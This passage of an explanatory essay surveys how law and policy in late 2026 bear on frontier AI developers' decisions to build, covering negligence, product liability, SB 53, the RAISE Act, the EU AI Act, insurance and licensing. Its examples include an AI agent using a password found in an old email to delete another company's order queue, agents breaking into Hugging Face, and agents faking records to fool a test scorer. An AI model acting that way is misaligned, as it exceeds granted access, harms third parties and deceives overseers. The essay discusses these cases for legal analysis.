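The first deadlines came two months later. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on time could therefore start work a month before there is a common standard for judging the company.

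The accord includes Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which none of the three frameworks above covers, and an auditor might catch a company that ignores its own rules. But these deadlines concern staff, audits and controls, and none of them sets a level of ability at which a company has to stop training. If a company's own framework allows it to build a model, an auditor could confirm that it followed the framework perfectly. (Laws with penalties are a separate matter.)

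### The case against Anthropic

The organisers of the November statement, which Pinker signed, cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). By 24 November, the Center for AI Safety had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signatories included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they probably wouldn't agree on what Anthropic should do.

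The statement cannot force Anthropic to change what it builds. It had some influence because it appeared while the company was offering shares to investors, but an investor might worry less about a catastrophe than about Anthropic slowing down.

Amodei had already answered the general charge in his September essay, arguing that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" was to build carefully, succeed commercially and make its rivals compete on safety. This is a coherent answer to people who think Anthropic shouldn't exist. It is less convincing as a defense of Anthropic's decision in February to make its most demanding standard conditional on its rivals' standards, even though it had wanted them to copy its own.

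### A fourteen-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced a limit that applies to Anthropic alone. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes future models more capable (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Amodei conceded that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses elsewhere in the essay, but said it would stop a new model from immediately improving the next one.

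How much this slows Anthropic depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose the next model needs 90 days of research at the old model's speed, and the new model makes that research s times as fast. If Anthropic waits w days before using it, the research takes

w + (90 − w) ÷ s

days in total.

| How much faster research gets | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 75 days | 77 days | 85 days |
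| 2 times | 45 days | 52 days | 75 days |
| 10 times | 9 days | 22 days | 63 days |

If new models speed up research only slightly, the 14-day wait delays Anthropic by only about two days. If they speed it up tenfold, the wait more than doubles the time between generations. The wait therefore has the largest effect in the situation Amodei fears most, but even then Anthropic could produce a new generation about every three weeks, which would leave people very little time to study each one.

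OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. It had promised concrete policies for pacing the frontier "soon" in October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

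OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds, starting with whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants rivals to follow the same rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

OpenAI would decide when a model has reached a threshold by using *perplexity*, a measure of loss, alongside other tests, which would matter a lot because loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning. Unlike most of the release rules, this proposal could stop a developer from building a more capable model. But OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass it, so nobody can yet tell which model, if any, it would stop.

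## The law: which harms a developer must foresee and who pays

Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop by publishing a new policy, but it cannot exempt itself from negligence law that way. Under that law, anyone who carelessly harms another person may have to pay for the damage. Negligence law is much older than AI, and courts have barely begun to apply it to AI agents. Newer statutes cover frontier models specifically, but they mostly require developers to publish information.

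### What counts as foreseeable

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took too little care and so caused the damage. British and American courts broadly agree that the defendant must have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, but not exactly how it happened.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Britain's highest court found for the boy because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew spilled oil in Sydney Harbour, and it caught fire and damaged a wharf. The judges accepted that the crew could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. The wharf's owners lost because, although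 the crew could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, fire was a different kind of damage.

Now suppose the manager of the online shop, tired of permission requests, gives the shop's AI assistant an administrator's password. One night the stock figures stop updating because a delivery company's server is rejecting a faulty order. The assistant finds the delivery company's password in an old email, logs in and deletes the whole queue of orders. The delivery company loses $5 million and sues both the shop and the AI developer.

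Nobody could have foreseen the old email, but the delivery company's lawyer will describe the harm more broadly, as an agent breaking into somebody else's system to get past an obstacle. By late 2026 a developer can hardly call that unforeseeable, because OpenAI's agents had done it to Hugging Face in July. The developer would have had a much better argument in 2021. The two sides will argue largely about how broadly to describe the harm, since "an AI did something bad" would make everything foreseeable and "an AI used a password from an old email" would make almost nothing foreseeable. A developer that can't forecast how capable its models will become, or when, may still be liable, because the legal test is mostly about the kind of harm.

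The delivery company also has to show carelessness. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which a defendant is careless if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a limited account for the assistant would have cost the shop $3,000 a year in extra work and removed a one in 500 annual chance of a $5 million loss. The expected harm, P times L, is $10,000 a year, which is more than the precaution would have cost, so the shop was careless. The developer could have built a safer default once for all its customers. If 10,000 shops use the assistant this way, the expected harm is $100 million a year, which would justify a great deal of engineering.

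The delivery company could still lose. Many courts don't award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, so the company would probably have to argue that deleted data is damaged property. The developer will also blame the shop for handing over the password, and a court may split the damages between the two.

### Whether a safer design existed

The delivery company could also argue that the agent is a defective product. In many American states, a victim who says that a product's design was defective has to point to a *reasonable alternative design*. This is a design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost, and whose absence made the product unreasonably dangerous. (In California, once a victim shows that the design caused the harm, the maker can have to prove that its benefits outweighed its risks.)

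The best alternative here is the same agent, except that it asks before using any password it wasn't given. The delivery company would need evidence that this change would have prevented the deletion and left the product useful to customers. The developer could reply that constant questions slow an agent down and that customers turn them off. That reply is a stronger argument against requiring approval for every step than against requiring it only for the use of such passwords.

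Plaintiffs would find it harder to present a less capable model as an alternative design. Courts are reluctant to treat a different product as a safer version of the same one, so they are unlikely to accept a car as a safer design for a motorcycle, for example. Design claims therefore give developers more reason to change permissions and defaults than to avoid training a capable model. Dangerous biology may be an exception. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering it out of a model's training data takes little extra compute, and victims of an AI-assisted biological attack could ask why the developer hadn't done so.

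A court may first have to decide whether software counts as a product. The law firm Edelson (2026), which sues AI companies, reported that several cases over harm by chatbots were pending in May and that courts were still working through such threshold questions.

### A developer's own warnings as evidence

Suppose the developer had published a safety report showing that its agent used passwords it hadn't been given in 2% of tests. American courts generally let a victim use a company's own statements against it, so the report would help show that the developer foresaw this kind of harm before selling the agent. If the report also described a setting that cut the rate to 0.1%, the victim could point to that setting as the alternative design.

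Vaguer admissions are weaker evidence that a developer could foresee a particular harm. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) mentions Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI development goes very badly. The estimate shows he takes the danger seriously, but a court can learn little from it about whether an agent will delete a delivery queue.

Using safety reports in this way could penalize developers for honesty, since one that never tested for the problem would have nothing to publish. But not testing is a poor defence, because negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have known. A published warning can also help the developer by showing that the shop knew the risk when it gave the agent its password, though it helps less against the delivery company, which never agreed to anything.

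American federal courts don't let victims use later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness. Victims therefore couldn't use OpenAI's stricter monitoring after the July attack to prove that its old monitoring was inadequate. The rule probably doesn't cover OpenAI's published account of what went wrong.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

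The law's text, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
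- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Read literally, this leaves out an attack in which a human hacker uses a model to black out a city but supervises the model closely. It also leaves out a thousand separate incidents that each do $2 million of damage.

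A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have most of the duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

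In this law, unlike in negligence, "foreseeable" determines which risks a developer's framework has to cover. The law sets no maximum level of risk, so a company whose framework let it build anything could comply. If a company voluntarily writes a stricter framework, the attorney general can fine it for breaking its own rules. The company can still loosen the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

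The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. The law may matter more in court, because it leaves other legal remedies intact and requires documents that are useful to victims.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the reporting duty is. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The attack might still count as a critical safety incident if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Some agents faked records during a test meant to measure hacking, but they were trying to fool a scorer, and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute almost every part of that definition.

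### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amendments removed most of what could have stopped a model's release. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that this version also had a narrower test of responsibility than California's, since the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and most of the duties California imposes on developers. Developers get 72 hours to report an incident, and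 fines rise to $3 million after a first violation. Victims can't sue under the Act, though they keep their rights under other laws.

One clause bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but it doesn't screen out dangerous models, because the statement has to give only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact details.

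### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the decision to build. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risks include reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole that could spread widely. The developer must test the model for these risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or order it to withdraw a model from the EU market. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

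A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign it promise to decide in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable, and to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its risk is within that limit. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. The companies propose their own limits, which is also a weakness of their safety frameworks, but here a regulator that can penalize them can challenge those limits. The Act's duties apply to models that a developer puts on the EU market, so they may not cover a research model that stays inside the company.

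In November 2025 the Commission announced plans to delay the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) reported. Those rules matter more to companies that use AI than to developers of frontier models.

The EU has also rewritten its product-liability law. The new rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and they count software as a product. A victim must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. Only individuals can claim, and not for property or data used for business. The delivery company would get nothing, but a customer might if an agent deleted their family photographs.

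A developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed this defence. The defence could help a developer whose model has an ability nobody expected. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over carelessly built AI.

### Federal attempts to override the states

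In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Such an order can lead to lawsuits, but it can't repeal a state law.

Congress can override a state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft bill that would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the draft spares laws of general applicability but could override three state laws on frontier developers. Illinois had just passed a frontier bill too, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI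 Goes Federal*. Negligence law would probably survive, but victims could lose some of the documents that help them sue under it, unless federal disclosure rules were as strong as the states'. In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes supporters who praise the act's requirements for transparency and independent assessments.

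Senate negotiators have considered a stronger draft bill, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of an unsafe model. It too would override state laws, and nobody had published its text by mid-September. A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. As of mid-November, Congress still hadn't regulated AI, though the Democrats who had just won control wanted to.

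| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the decision to build |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence and American product liability | In force, with few rulings on AI | Indirect, through the expected cost of lawsuits |
| California's SB 53 | In force; federal agencies have orders to challenge state AI laws | Mostly disclosure, but developers must obey their own frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Amended; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same, plus registration |
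| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Direct, for models intended for the EU market |
| EU product liability | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Indirect, through the expected cost of claims |
| Senate draft | Not law | Direct if the design duty survives; the blocking power covers only release |

### When the loss is larger than the company

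Lawsuits deter a developer only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $2 trillion, and a safeguard costing $3 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.1%.

| Who decides | Most they can lose | Average yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $3 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all the harm | $2 trillion | $18 billion | Yes |
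| The developer | $100 billion | $0.9 billion | No |
| The developer, with $5 billion of insurance | $105 billion | $0.945 billion | No |
| The developer, with $250 billion of insurance | $350 billion | $3.15 billion | Yes |

(The last two rows assume that insurers charge exactly the payout they expect and lower the price when the developer adds the safeguard.)

The developer would leave out a safeguard worth six times its cost, even though every victim could prove their case and the court would award full damages. A company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly what investors expected of Anthropic, would buy the safeguard because it has fifteen times as much to lose. But most of that value is in shares that would collapse after a disaster, so the victims still couldn't collect it.

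Victims may also be unable to prove who caused their loss. After an AI-assisted epidemic, investigators might never learn which model the attacker used. If they did, the developer could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model, a legal version of the argument that others will build it anyway. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the developer's expected saving would fall to $0.45 billion. Extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a lasting loss of human control would leave no court able to enforce a judgment.

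Four advocacy groups have therefore sued in advance, asking a San Francisco court on 12 November 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They argue in the complaint, quoted in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), that no other industry may treat unsafe products, "much less ones that could kill us all", as inevitable. They rely partly on the companies' own statements about the danger. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources to deal with the threat, as Australasian Lawyer also reports.

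If the plaintiffs won, the court's order would apply directly to the decision to build. But to grant it, a judge would have to halt an industry over a disaster that hasn't happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, published in September, had already reported lawyers' doubts that such suits could work.

### Strict liability

Under *strict liability*, a developer must pay for harm its system causes, however careful it was. Most American states apply this rule to companies that blast rock with explosives. Under negligence law, a developer that takes all reasonable care isn't liable for the risk that remains, so it has no legal reason to weigh that risk when deciding whether to build a model. Strict liability would give it a reason to do so, because it would have to pay for any resulting harm.

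One objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for their customers' recklessness. Another is that developers receive only part of the benefit of a useful model, so making them pay for all its harm could stop them building models that do more good than harm. Supporters can answer by limiting strict liability to a few dangerous abilities and letting courts charge careless customers their share. Neither change would enable the developer to pay for the $2 trillion disaster, because it would still have only $100 billion.

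### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an accident could easily have been a catastrophe too large for the developer to pay for. The added damages would reflect the risk of that catastrophe, so developers would pay for the risk before a catastrophe happened.

In the example, a disaster would leave $1.9 trillion of harm unpaid. If there are on average 100 near misses for each disaster, the developer should pay an extra $19 billion in punitive damages for each near miss. For the delivery company's $5 million loss, that would be 3,800 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has indicated that it will rarely accept punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation. California also generally requires malice, oppression or fraud before a court can award them.

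Legislatures could relax the state rules, but not the constitutional limit. No one knows whether there are 100 near misses for each disaster or 10,000. Penalties this large would also give developers a strong reason to hide accidents. A supporter can reply that charging nothing for the risk of catastrophe is certainly wrong, and that even a rough charge would be closer to the right amount. Hiding accidents would be harder if reporting laws covered near misses, but SB 53 mostly doesn't cover them.

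### Compulsory insurance

A law could forbid developers to train or release a powerful model without enough insurance. They would then pay for part of the risk every year through premiums, before any accident, and insurers could demand safeguards that developers would rather skip.

Finding enough insurance is difficult. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think that cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers work together. But even $5 billion would make almost no difference in the table above. Most of the risk currently falls under older policies that don't mention AI and weren't priced for it, and insurers have begun to exclude AI from cover. Agents improve so quickly that past claims are a poor guide to prices, so Trout and colleagues suggest also using tests of each system. More than 80% of deployments use models from three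 companies, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, and government support. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though many of his co-authors don't.) Government support could make developers less careful, because taxpayers would bear the worst losses. The United States partly addresses this problem in nuclear power by requiring all reactor owners to help pay after a serious accident at any plant. A similar rule would give AI developers a financial reason, which competition doesn't give them, to care whether their rivals are safe.

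### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's permission to train or use a model above some threshold, and would have to show that the model was safe enough. This is the most direct remedy, and it doesn't depend on victims surviving to sue.

Like developers, the regulator would have no way yet to prove such a model safe, so it might refuse every model or approve any that came with enough paperwork. Large companies could afford the process more easily than newcomers, and developers in other countries could keep building without approval. Supporters reply that if nobody can show that a model is safe, the developer shouldn't be free to assume it is. A high threshold for requiring approval would exempt small companies, and the country could require foreign developers to meet the same standard to sell there, though that wouldn't affect foreign models that are never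 sold there.

A licence would also have to cover training and internal use, or it would miss models like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.
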